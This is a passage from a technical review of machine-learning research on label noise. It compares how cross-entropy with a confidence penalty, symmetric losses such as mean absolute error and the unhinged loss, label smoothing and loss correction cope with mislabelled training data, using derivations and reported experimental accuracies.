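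Recent experiments mostly agree that a network learns to predict the true class of a mislabelled example before it memorises the wrong label. With 40% symmetric noise on MNIST, Baygorrea and Gomes found that their network predicted the true class for 96% of mislabelled training images after five epochs. It had memorised 10% of the wrong labels by epoch 12, half by epoch 20, and 98% by epoch 200. Test accuracy fell from a peak of 96.5% to 65.9%. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes the same order in language models trained on addition problems, some with wrong answers. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct sum for nearly all the problems with wrong training answers, and they learned the wrong answers only later.

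Asymmetric noise makes memorisation harder to recognise. When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced 40% of the labels in each class with the next digit, the network predicted the replacement label for 21% of the mislabelled images after one epoch. Because the network was confusing the classes generally, this figure would have been 19% even if its predictions had been unrelated to which images were mislabelled. Only the other 2 percentage points could reflect the fitting of individual labels. After correcting for this, memorisation reached 10% at about epoch 7.

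The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, which found that full-batch training fitted wrong labels first. Its explanation also involves the gradient, to which a mislabelled example can contribute more than a correctly labelled one. The part of the account about the size of each example's contribution may therefore hold more generally than the part about the order of learning.

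Memorisation also does not always destroy what the network has learned. In the arithmetic networks of the same study, the correct rule survived even with 80% wrong labels, and keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights restored nearly perfect test accuracy. The language models in *Reason to Rote* learned to reproduce the wrong training answers but still solved new additions almost perfectly, without any such change to their weights. A method that reduces memorisation will improve accuracy only if memorisation was interfering with the shared pattern.

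### How the penalty could change the balance

A network is less confident when it starts to memorise than the example with 1,000 photographs suggests. Suppose the network cannot yet tell apart the photographs of class 1, of which 60% carry label 1 and 20% carry each of the other two labels. It gives them all the same prediction, which under plain cross-entropy settles at the label frequencies: 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Baygorrea and Gomes measured a mean training confidence of 0.61 at around epoch 6 with 40% noise and 0.74 at around epoch 4 with 20% noise, which fits this account well.

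With β = 1, the best shared prediction is flatter, at 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27, but the penalty does not weaken the wrong labels. At the best shared prediction the slopes cancel across the group, so the prediction plus the penalty's slope must equal the label frequencies. Each photograph's total slope is therefore the label frequencies minus its own one-hot label, which does not depend on the penalty. The total slopes are (−0.40, 0.20, 0.20) for a photograph with the right label and (0.60, −0.80, 0.20) for one with label 2.

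When the network begins to tell individual photographs apart, the gradients from the wrong labels are therefore exactly as large as they would be without the penalty. These labels also have a smaller gap to overcome, because the true class leads by only 0.55 in logits, compared with 1.10 under plain cross-entropy. Nothing at this stage suggests that the penalty delays memorisation.

The penalty could help later, once the network has fitted the correctly labelled photographs individually. When a photograph's label has a probability of 0.99, the slope of plain cross-entropy with respect to the labelled logit is only −0.010. If an update for another photograph lowers that logit by 0.1, the slope becomes −0.011. Fitted photographs therefore do little to counteract the updates that fit the wrong labels.

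With three classes and β = 1, the same photograph stops at a probability of 0.68. The cross-entropy slope there is −0.32 and the penalty's slope is +0.32, so the photograph contributes nothing to the gradient. If a disturbance lowers its labelled logit by 0.1, the total slope becomes −0.033, three times as large as under plain cross-entropy, and training pushes the logit back up. Since correctly labelled examples usually outnumber mislabelled ones, this resistance could slow memorisation wherever fitting a wrong label disturbs the predictions for similar photographs.

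This argument has two weaknesses. A wrong label that the network has already memorised becomes equally resistant to correction. And a network with enough dimensions can fit a wrong label without disturbing other examples, in which case their resistance makes no difference. Liu and colleagues did not test the entropy penalty, and their theorem does not cover it.

The closest theoretical support is for a different technique, in which the labels change at random from step to step. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (2025) shows that the network's use of the shared pattern and its memorisation of individual inputs both grow exponentially at first. Later, the changing labels keep memorisation within a fixed range while use of the shared pattern continues to grow. A disturbance applied to all examples alike can therefore favour the shared pattern.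 But the proof relies on random label changes, whereas the entropy penalty adds no randomness and leaves each wrong label in place throughout training.

### Training curves with and without the penalty

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise. In each of the 20 superclasses, they picked two classes and swapped 40% of the labels between them. The noise affected 40 of the 100 classes and made 16% of all labels wrong. During training, they tracked how well the network fit the wrong labels and measured entropy separately on the clean and mislabelled parts of the training set.

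Entropy was much higher on both parts with the penalty than with plain cross-entropy, as expected of a term that treats right and wrong labels alike. The penalised network also finished with higher test accuracy. Wang and colleagues use the curves for wrong labels to show that their own method, which gradually replaces labels with the network's predictions, fitted the fewest wrong labels. They do not discuss how the penalty compared with plain cross-entropy on this measure. The experiment therefore links higher entropy to better accuracy but does not establish that reduced memorisation was the cause.

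Their form of the loss also complicates the comparison. At ε = 0.5 it halves the weight of the cross-entropy, while the learning rate and weight decay stay the same. This is equivalent to using the penalty at β = 1 with half the learning rate and twice the weight decay. Either change could affect memorisation independently of the entropy term.

*ProSelfLC* (2022), an extended version of the work, reports both the best test accuracy during training and the final test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise. The drop from the best to the final accuracy indirectly measures the harm done by memorisation.

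| Noise rate | Peak accuracy, cross-entropy | Peak accuracy, with penalty | Later drop, cross-entropy | Later drop, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68.4% | 69.5% | 6.5 points | 3.4 points |
| 40% | 63.0% | 63.9% | 15.4 points | 9.8 points |
| 60% | 55.9% | 55.0% | 23.7 points | 16.2 points |

The penalty raised or lowered the peak by about one point, but reduced the later drop by between a third and a half. This matches the argument that its benefit comes late in training. The benefit is limited, though, because a drop of 16 points is still severe. All the runs used the same random seed, so the small differences between the peaks may be due to chance.

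The clearest sign of reduced memorisation comes from a protein experiment in the same paper, in which a small transformer classified proteins as membrane-bound or water-soluble. Of the 6,622 training proteins, 2,877 had no known class and received random labels. The network's predictions agreed with 84.8% of the training labels after training with plain cross-entropy, and with 72.8% after training with the penalty.

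A network that ignored the random labels would match half of them by chance. It would agree with about 72% of all the training labels if it classified the remaining proteins as accurately as the penalised network classified new ones, and 78% if it fitted them perfectly. The penalised network's agreement is within this range. The agreement of the network trained with plain cross-entropy is above it, so that network must have memorised some of the random labels. It was also less accurate on the test set, at 84.2% against the penalised network's 89.4%.

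When the researchers left out the proteins with random labels, the penalty reduced agreement with the training labels only from 99.3% to 98.8%, so it did not simply prevent the network from fitting its data. This is the result one would expect if correctly labelled examples preserved the shared pattern, but a single small dataset with two classes is not enough to confirm that explanation.

### Limited capacity and limited time

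Cheng and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer smaller networks. They prove that, for symmetric noise above a certain rate, the larger of two function classes has the worse upper bound on its error. A worse bound does not guarantee a larger error, however. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, once the arithmetic networks were large enough to fit all the labels, increasing their size further improved or maintained test accuracy. With stronger weight decay, a network had to be larger to fit every label.

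The entropy penalty probably does not limit capacity in this sense. If a network can fit a set of labels confidently, it can fit them less confidently by scaling down its final layer. The penalty discourages high confidence but does not rule out any assignment of labels to examples.

A regulariser can target memorisation more directly than the entropy penalty does. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds a second output to the network that tries to predict random labels, and measures memorisation by that output's accuracy. In a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, a regulariser based on this measure reduced the fit to the wrong labels, while the fit to the correct ones stayed high even at large regularisation strengths. Test accuracy peaked at a strength where memorisation had clearly fallen. The entropy penalty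 has no comparable way to distinguish fitting wrong labels from fitting correct ones.

Limiting the training time has stronger support. In the ResNet-18 experiment with 40% noise, plain cross-entropy reached 63.0% at its best epoch, while the penalised network was at 54.1% when training ended. This comparison favours early stopping, because choosing the best epoch required correctly labelled test images. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) presents Label Wave, a method intended to remove this requirement. When a network begins to fit wrong labels, it also starts to forget examples it had already learned, so its predictions on the training set become less stable. Label Wave counts how many of these predictions change between checks and stops training when the count reaches its first minimum.

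## Why a strong penalty makes cross-entropy tolerant of symmetric noise

With unlimited data and a model that can represent any prediction, the confidence penalty gives no more protection against symmetric noise than plain cross-entropy does. Any benefit must come from having finite data or a model that cannot represent every prediction. The main theoretical account of that benefit concerns very strong penalties. As the penalty weight β grows, the penalised loss approaches a least-squares fit, in which symmetric noise shrinks the logits without changing their order, but this happens only at values of β far above those used in practice.

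### The optimum with unlimited data

Suppose a training set holds endless copies of each photograph, each copy with a freshly drawn label, and let r_i be the share of copies with label i. The average loss for the photograph is −Σ r_i log p_i − βH(p). Its slopes are those of a single example with r_i in place of the one-hot label, so at the minimum

r_i = p_i(1 + β(log p_i + H(p)))

The penalty makes the prediction flatter than the label frequencies but keeps the classes in the same order. Since r_i cannot be negative, neither can the bracket. If p_i is larger than p_j, the bracket is also larger for class i, so r_i is larger than r_j. The most frequent label therefore gets the highest probability at every β.

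Symmetric noise also preserves the order. If π_i is the probability of class i when all labels are correct, then

r_i = aπ_i + ρ/(C − 1), with a = 1 − ρC/(C − 1)

The factor a is positive as long as the noise rate ρ is below (C − 1)/C, which is 90% for ten classes. With ρ = 0.4 and C = 10, a is 0.56. For an unmistakable cat photograph, plain cross-entropy reproduces the label frequencies and gives "cat" a probability of 0.60. With β = 1, "cat" has a probability of 0.31 and each other class has 0.077. Both predictions are correct because "cat" is the most probable class in each.

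For two classes, *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves a general version of this result. If the model is unrestricted and the loss favours the more likely class at its optimum, symmetric noise does not change the best classifier. This can fail for restricted models. The paper also restates a 2010 theorem by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio about linear classifiers and a family of convex losses that includes two-class cross-entropy. In their example, a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, yet any amount of symmetric noise reduces the trained classifier to chance accuracy, even with unlimited data. This happens because a linear classifier cannot adjust its prediction for each input separately, so minimising the loss means trading errors on some inputs against errors on others.

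### Losses that tolerate symmetric noise

Some losses avoid this problem for every model. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss L symmetric if its sum over all possible labels is the same constant K for every prediction:

Σ_j L(p, j) = K

The proof that such a loss tolerates symmetric noise is short. Let R be a classifier's average loss with correct labels. Under noise, a label is correct with probability 1 − ρ, and otherwise it is one of the C − 1 wrong labels, whose losses add up to K minus the loss on the correct label. The average loss under noise is therefore

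(1 − ρ)R + (ρ/(C − 1))(K − R) = aR + Kρ/(C − 1)

When a, the same factor as before, is positive, the noisy average is a rescaled and shifted copy of the clean one, so the same classifier minimises both. The argument needs no assumption about the model or the data.

The standard example is the mean absolute error (MAE), the sum of the absolute differences between the prediction and the one-hot label, which equals 2 − 2p_y. Its sum over all C labels is always 2C − 2. For the photograph with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the three possible labels give losses of 0.67, 1.51 and 1.82, which add up to 4. The sum of the cross-entropy losses varies with the prediction. It is 4.22 for the photograph, 3.30 for a uniform prediction and 6.43 when the photograph's logits are doubled, and it grows without limit as predictions become more confident.

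Ghosh and colleagues compared MAE and cross-entropy on clean test data. With 60% symmetric noise, accuracy on MNIST was 98.0% with MAE and 58.9% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, it was 53.3% with MAE and 30.8% with cross-entropy. The sum of squared error over labels varies, but stays between C − 1 and 2C − 2. Squared error came close to MAE on both datasets, at 97.7% and 52.6%. But on two of their text datasets, squared error did no better than cross-entropy at the same noise rate.

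Networks are hard to train with MAE. Its slope with respect to the labelled logit is −2p_y(1 − p_y), compared with −(1 − p_y) for cross-entropy. A mislabelled photograph whose wrong label has a probability of 0.05 therefore pushes that label's logit up only a tenth as strongly as under cross-entropy (0.095 instead of 0.95). But correct labels start with low probabilities too. In an untrained network with 100 classes, p_y is about 0.01, and the slope is 50 times smaller than under cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet on clean CIFAR-100 labels and reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 epochs with MAE, compared with 39.9% in seven epochs with cross-entropy.

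Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalised cross-entropy as a compromise:

L_q = (1 − p_y^q)/q

The generalised cross-entropy loss, (1 − p_y^q)/q, where p_y is the predicted probability of the given label, approaches cross-entropy as q approaches zero and equals half of MAE at q = 1. Its gradient for each example is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y^q. At q = 0.7, this factor is 0.12 for a label with a probability of 0.05 and 0.93 for a label with a probability of 0.90. The sum of the loss over all C possible labels varies between (C − C^(1−q))/q and (C − 1)/q, or between 11.4 and 12.9 for ten classes at q = 0.7. A narrower range reduces how much symmetric noise can worsen the solution.

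Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) propose a second compromise in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*. To ordinary cross-entropy they add a reverse term, −Σ p_i log q_i, which swaps the prediction p and the one-hot label q. Because log 0 is negative infinity, they replace it with a negative constant A. The reverse term then equals −A(1 − p_y), a multiple of MAE. Despite its name, the combined loss is not symmetric in the sense of Ghosh and colleagues, since it still contains ordinary cross-entropy.

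These losses become tolerant of noise in the opposite way to the confidence penalty. With unlimited data and 40% noise, the predictions for the cat photograph are as follows.

| Loss | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with penalty, β = 1 | 0.31 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.60 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.998 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 |

MAE and its relatives make the network nearly certain of the most frequent label, while the penalty moves it towards equal probabilities. Wang, Ma and colleagues wanted more confidence because they had concluded that cross-entropy learns difficult classes too little, besides overfitting wrong labels on easier ones. When they trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, the network's confidence in the correct class averaged only about 0.5 on the correctly labelled images of one difficult class.

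### Cross-entropy contains a symmetric loss

At ordinary strengths, the confidence penalty does not make cross-entropy symmetric. With three classes and β = 1, the loss summed over labels is 0 for a uniform prediction, 1.73 for the photograph's prediction and 5.11 after its logits double, a wider spread than without the penalty. The sum also remains unbounded, because the penalty can subtract at most Cβ log C while the cross-entropy part grows indefinitely.

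A rearrangement shows why the penalty might still help. Let z̄ be the average of the logits. Cross-entropy on a one-hot label equals −z_y + log Σ_i exp(z_i), so the penalised loss is

L = −(z_y − z̄) + [log Σ_i exp(z_i) − z̄ − βH(p)]

Only the first term depends on the label, and it is symmetric because the deviations from the average add up to zero. Shoham, Avidor and Israel (2021) call this term the multi-category unhinged loss in *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise*. It extends a two-class loss that van Rooyen and colleagues obtained by removing the floor at zero from the hinge loss of support vector machines. In a simulation based on Long and Servedio's construction, with 800 training examples and 40% noise, the two-class version made no errors, while the hinge loss misclassified 42% of test examples on average.

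In *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) prove that every loss splits in this way into a symmetric part and a part that does not depend on the label, and that the split is unique up to constants. They also prove that the unhinged loss is essentially the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and does not increase as the labelled logit rises. The unhinged loss has no minimum, because raising the labelled logit always lowers it, and the bracket restrains the logit.

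Symmetric noise shrinks the average of the first term by the factor a and leaves the bracket unchanged. Multiplying a whole loss by a constant does not move its minimum, so training on noisy labels is equivalent, on average, to training on clean labels with the bracket multiplied by 1/a. At 40% noise and ten classes, 1/a is 1.8. Symmetric noise thus acts as extra regularisation and changes the predicted classes only if that regularisation does.

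### The least-squares limit

A strong penalty keeps the logits close together, where the bracket has a simple form. Expanding both log Σ exp(z_i) and H(p) around equal logits, and dropping constants and higher-order terms, gives

L ≈ −(z_y − z̄) + ((1 + β)/2C) Σ_i (z_i − z̄)²

In the factor 1 + β, the 1 comes from cross-entropy and the β from the penalty. Completing the square turns the quadratic approximation of the loss into a least-squares fit. Measured from the average logit, the target is (C − 1)/(1 + β) for the labelled class and −1/(1 + β) for every other class, so the labelled class's logit should exceed each of the others by C/(1 + β).

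A least-squares fit depends on the average of its targets. For examples of one true class, symmetric noise multiplies every averaged target by the same factor a, which is 0.56 at 40% noise with ten classes. If a model can multiply any logits it produces by any positive constant, its best fit to the shrunken targets is 0.56 times its best fit to the original ones. The largest logit remains the largest, so no predicted class changes. Most classification networks can rescale their logits this way because their last layer is linear.

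Shoham and colleagues prove this result for the unhinged loss plus any quadratic penalty on the logits that is positive away from zero. They argue that cross-entropy with a general penalty behaves the same way as the penalty's coefficient goes to infinity. They describe such losses as becoming symmetric, in the sense that the part of the loss that depends on the label is symmetric and the rest becomes quadratic over the range of logits that matters. The sum of the penalised loss over labels is still not constant. Van Rooyen and colleagues earlier proved a related limit for two-class linear models under strong weight shrinkage.

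### How far the theory reaches

The entropy penalty does not satisfy the definitions in the main theorems. Shoham and colleagues require a penalty with a single minimum at zero logits, but entropy is highest whenever all logits are equal, whatever their common value. They suggest subtracting the last logit from the others, which removes this ambiguity without changing the probabilities. They introduce this step with "roughly speaking" and do not work through a proof, and the paper contains no experiments.

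A more serious difficulty is that the theorem for general models does not cover deep networks with trainable hidden layers and a linear output layer. The theorem assumes that, at some setting of the parameters, all logits are zero and every small change to the parameters alters some logits to first order. These networks have no such setting. If the output layer's parameters are all zero, small changes to the hidden layers have no effect on the logits. If the logits are zero but the output layer's parameters are not all zero, multiplying those parameters by a constant has no effect. A separate theorem covers linear classifiers on fixed features, such as the outputs of a frozen pretrained network. For a network trained throughout, the least-squares argument is a plausible approximation but not a proven limit.

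The approximation also requires the logits to be much closer together than they are in practice. The next table compares the least-squares lead with the exact one for a single free example and ten classes.

| β | Least-squares lead | Exact lead | Probability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.10 | 0.48 |
| 2.5 | 2.86 | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.11 |

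The least-squares lead is close to the exact one only when β is much larger than the number of classes. Pereyra and colleagues chose strengths between 0.1 and 2.5, where the least-squares lead can be more than double the exact one. With 100 classes, the theory would require a β in the thousands. At such strengths, the network gives its preferred class barely more than an equal share of the probability.

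A loss can also tolerate noise without producing an accurate classifier. For example, a loss that is zero for every prediction is perfectly symmetric but useless. A small example in the style of Long and Servedio shows how a strong penalty can achieve tolerance while reducing accuracy. Suppose a quarter of the inputs are (1, 0), a quarter are (0.05, 0.25) and half are (0.05, −0.05), and all of them belong to the same one of two classes. A linear classifier without a constant term can classify every input correctly, for example with weights 1 and 0.

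| Share of labels flipped | Error, plain cross-entropy | Error, very strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |

Trained on clean labels, plain cross-entropy finds weights that classify every input correctly. With 40% noise, it misclassifies the third input. In the least-squares limit, the classifier misclassifies that input at both noise rates, so it meets the definition of noise tolerance exactly, but only because it already makes the error when trained on clean labels.

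The proofs cover only symmetric noise. When some wrong labels are more common than others, the noise changes the pattern of the average target as well as its size, so the argument no longer guarantees the same predictions.

### One finite set of labels

The theory compares averages over all the ways noise could have affected the labels. But a real training set has one label per photograph, and the wrong labels stay wrong throughout training. MAE on such a set approaches zero, its minimum, only if the network predicts every given label with near certainty, including the wrong ones. A network that can memorise the whole set therefore minimises MAE by memorising it. The same is true of the least-squares fit, whose target for a mislabelled photograph gives the wrong class the largest value. The averaging that makes noise harmless happens only while the network makes similar predictions for similar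 photographs.

Statistical theory bounds the gap between one sample and the average if the model is simple enough for the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, for a symmetric loss and a model with finite capacity, the error after training on noisy labels approaches the best achievable error as the number of examples grows. In their argument, noise multiplies the allowance for limited data by 1/a, or 1.8 in the running example. This allowance is small only when there are many more examples than the model could label arbitrarily. Large networks can fit random labels on their entire training sets, so the allowance is not small for them. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (Majumdar, Deo and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer large-sample guarantee for neural classifiers, which holds even when many parameter settings produce the same predictions. It also applies to a fixed set of possible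 networks as the amount of data grows.

Experiments with the unhinged loss show roughly how much of the theoretical tolerance holds in practice. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, scaling the logits to a fixed norm so that the unhinged loss could not decrease without bound. They chose each loss's settings at 80% symmetric noise and used them at every noise rate. The figures are test accuracies averaged over three runs.

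| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 69.7% | 77.3% | 47.8% |
| Mean absolute error | 88.8% | 84.3% | 16.7% | 7.3% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 93.5% | 74.3% | 61.4% | 56.4% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 93.0% | 87.9% | 76.4% | 48.4% |
| Unhinged | 93.0% | 86.2% | 74.7% | 59.9% |
| Unhinged combined with MAE | 92.6% | 88.2% | 74.0% | 65.9% |

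The unhinged loss does much better than cross-entropy under noise and loses little on clean labels, which supports the idea that the symmetric part of cross-entropy is worth isolating. But noise still lowers its accuracy by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on CIFAR-100, whereas a fully tolerant method would lose nothing. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues kept the learning rate constant for the first 95% of training instead of lowering it gradually, the unhinged loss reached 65.6% on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, nearly 6 points more. The symmetry of the loss cannot explain this gain, which came from the training schedule. They also did not test the entropy penalty, which restrains the logits differently from a fixed length, so these results are not direct evidence of its effect.

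*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) derives a convex version of generalised cross-entropy, which is not convex in the logits and tends to underfit datasets with many classes. It does this by minimising the worst average loss over a set of plausible data distributions. Like cross-entropy, the new loss is −z_y plus a convex term that does not depend on the label, so symmetric noise again weakens only the unhinged part. With 40% noise, it reached 52.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 51.4% for the original generalised cross-entropy and 42.3% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 the original was marginally ahead, at 83.8% against 83.5%. These figures come from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, so they do not show what happens if training continues.

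In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) tracked accuracy during training on CIFAR-100 with artificial and human noise, using generalised cross-entropy and a combination of two losses designed for noise tolerance. Accuracy rose quickly with both, then levelled off or fell in several of the noisy settings, which they attribute to the networks gradually fitting wrong labels. A loss can also be exactly symmetric and still reduce accuracy. Normalised cross-entropy divides the cross-entropy for the given label by the sum of the cross-entropies for all labels, so its values across all labels always add up to one. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, it reached 75.2% with clean labels, 15 points below plain cross-entropy, and 69.5% with 40% symmetric noise.

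## Label smoothing compared with the confidence penalty

Label smoothing changes the training target, whereas the confidence penalty adds a term to the loss, but mathematically they differ only in the direction of one KL divergence. Much of the theory and evidence on softened training under label noise concerns label smoothing. Some explanations for its success apply equally to the confidence penalty, while others depend on properties the penalty lacks.

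### One divergence in two directions

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in 2015. The target gives the annotated class a probability of 1 − α + α/C and every other class α/C, so with ten classes and α = 0.1 these are 0.91 and 0.01. Writing out the cross-entropy with this target and dividing by 1 − α, which does not move the minimum, gives

−log p_y + (α/(1 − α)) KL(u‖p) + constant

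The confidence penalty, in the same form, is

−log p_y + β KL(p‖u) + constant

Pereyra and colleagues pointed out this relationship, but their paper has a minus sign before KL(u‖p). With that sign, the loss would reward confident predictions and could fall without limit. Meister and colleagues give both divergences with the correct plus sign.

Label smoothing penalises KL(u‖p), which gives every class equal weight and so grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. The confidence penalty uses KL(p‖u), which weights each class by its predicted probability, so a class with almost no probability contributes almost nothing, and the total never exceeds log C. Suppose a ten-class network gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of about 0.5 each and each of the other eight classes one in a million. KL(p‖u) is 1.61 for this prediction, less than the 1.80 for a prediction that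 gives one class 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each, because the second prediction concentrates more of its probability on one class. KL(u‖p) is 8.89 for the first prediction and 1.85 for the second, because the first gives eight classes almost no probability.

The slopes of the two penalties differ even more. The slope of KL(u‖p) with respect to logit i is p_i − 1/C, which does not approach zero as a prediction saturates. The next table compares the penalties for ten classes, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.24, when all classes except the most likely one have equal probability.

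| Probability of the leading class | Slope of the smoothing term | Slope of the entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.044 | 0.134 |
| 0.91 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.016 |
| 0.9999 | 0.100 | 0.0003 |

Label smoothing counteracts extremely confident predictions hundreds of times more strongly than the confidence penalty's entropy term does, but it counteracts moderately confident ones more weakly.

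*Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method between these extremes. Variational learning fits a distribution over the network's weights instead of a single set, which in effect smooths each example's label by a different amount. The amount is small when the prediction is close to zero or one, where the entropy term also fades.

### Matching the strengths

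For a single example whose logits can move freely, training with label smoothing brings the prediction to the smoothed target. The confidence penalty also gives equal probabilities to all classes other than the label, so some penalty weight β produces the same final prediction. That weight is β = 1/(qm), where q is the label's probability in the smoothed target and m is the difference between the label's logit and each of the others at that prediction.

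| α | Label's probability, 10 classes | Matching β | Label's probability, 100 classes | Matching β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.901 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.802 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.505 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 7.0 | 0.109 | 3.7 |

A given α limits the model's confidence in the label to almost the same value for any number of classes. With a given β, the limit falls as the number of classes grows. For example, a β of 0.24 limits confidence to 0.91 with ten classes, 0.73 with 100 and 0.57 with 1,000. This makes α easier to transfer between datasets.

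Matched penalties still behave differently when many examples share a prediction. For example, with 40% symmetric noise, 60% of unmistakable cat photographs carry the right label. The model's probability of "cat" for such photographs settles at 0.55 under label smoothing with α = 0.1, and at 0.47 under the confidence penalty with β = 0.24.

The two methods also differ in how strongly they resist changes to a fitted example's logit. If an update for another photograph lowers the labelled logit by 0.1 from the stopping point, the total slope becomes −0.0095 with smoothing (in the rescaled form above) and −0.0031 with the entropy term. If such resistance from correctly labelled examples slows memorisation, smoothing should slow it more, because its slope here is about three times as steep.

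### The regularisers in between

Meister and colleagues place the two penalties at the ends of a continuous family. For a number s between zero and one, they mix the uniform distribution with the prediction and measure how much the entropy of the mixture exceeds the average entropy of its parts:

J_s = [H((1 − s)u + sp) − (1 − s)H(u) − sH(p)] / (s(1 − s))

J_s approaches the confidence penalty, KL(p‖u), as s approaches zero, and the smoothing term, KL(u‖p), as s approaches one. At s = ½, it is four times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are.

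On the three translation datasets that Meister and colleagues used, the best intermediate setting of s scored at most 0.3 BLEU points above the better of label smoothing and the confidence penalty. The average entropy of a trained model's predictions was a much better predictor of its BLEU score than s was, and the paper bases its claim that there is nothing special about label smoothing on this result. However, a wider range of regularisation strengths worked well near the confidence-penalty end, which made that end easier to tune. Among models of equal entropy, those trained with the confidence penalty gave 54% of words a probability below e⁻¹⁰ (about 1 in 22,000), compared with 38% for those trained with label smoothing.

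These results are for language generation without deliberately corrupted labels. In Pereyra and colleagues' image experiments, which also used ordinary labels, smoothing gave a test error 0.06 percentage points higher than the penalty did on MNIST and 0.12 points higher on CIFAR-10.

### Smoothing as extra noise

Label smoothing seems counterproductive when labels are noisy, because on average it has the same effect as adding more noise. If a training procedure replaced each label, every time it used the example, with a class drawn uniformly from all C classes with probability α, the average loss would be exactly the label smoothing loss. If 20% of the labels have already been redrawn in this way, smoothing with α = 0.1 gives the same average target as redrawing 28% without smoothing.

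Unlike the original noise, the added noise changes from step to step, so there is no fixed wrong label to memorise. Smoothing averages over the added noise, which removes the randomness. On the Penn Treebank, Pereyra and colleagues reached a test perplexity of 77.7 with randomly drawn label noise and 76.6 with smoothing, both at a strength of 0.1. The theory in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* concerns random flips, so it does not directly cover smoothing.

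Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, sharpened the puzzle by comparing smoothing with loss correction. Loss correction uses a known or estimated noise transition matrix T to undo the effect of the noise. Backward correction multiplies the vector of losses for all possible labels by the inverse of T. For symmetric noise, this amounts to replacing the one-hot label with

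(one-hot label − αu)/(1 − α), with α = ρC/(C − 1)

Backward correction subtracts a multiple of the uniform distribution, whereas smoothing adds one. With ten classes and α = 0.2, the corrected target is 1.225 for the given label and −0.025 for every other class. The average of these targets over the noise equals the true one-hot label, so backward correction gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean labels.

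That guarantee does not apply to a fixed set of labels. For a single example, a target of 1.225 for the given label and −0.025 for each other class makes the loss fall without limit as the predicted probability of the given label approaches 1, even if that label is wrong. Backward correction therefore encourages memorisation more than plain cross-entropy does when the network can fit each example separately.

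Forward correction instead applies the noise model T to the predicted probabilities and compares the result with the given label. In the same example, the loss is −log(0.8p_y + 0.02), which cannot exceed about 3.9. A label that strongly contradicts the network's prediction has little influence. When the network gives the labelled class a probability of only 0.001, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's logit is −0.04, compared with −1.00 under cross-entropy.

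### What smoothing did on noisy images

Lukasik and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with uniformly chosen ones and measured accuracy on clean test images. For CIFAR they trained small residual networks, with 16 to 64 filters per layer, and averaged five runs. The table shows test accuracy when smoothing and both corrections use α = 0.1.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Forward correction | Backward correction |
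|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 57.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 54.9% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

Smoothing added three to four points everywhere, while backward correction, which is unbiased in theory, did worse than no correction. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the corrections, for which theory prescribes an α of about 0.2. When Lukasik and colleagues varied α, all the methods did best on CIFAR with values far above the true noise rate. Backward correction then beat plain cross-entropy, and loss correction generally gave the highest accuracy. But when they estimated the noise transition matrix T from the noisy data, as a practitioner would have to, neither correction improved on cross-entropy by more than about a quarter of a point,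 and one backward correction result was 1.2 points worse.

The benefit was smaller on ImageNet. A ResNet-v2-50 reached 70.9% with cross-entropy, 71.6% with label smoothing at α = 0.2, and 70.6% with label smoothing at α = 0.6. Forward correction reached 73.4%.

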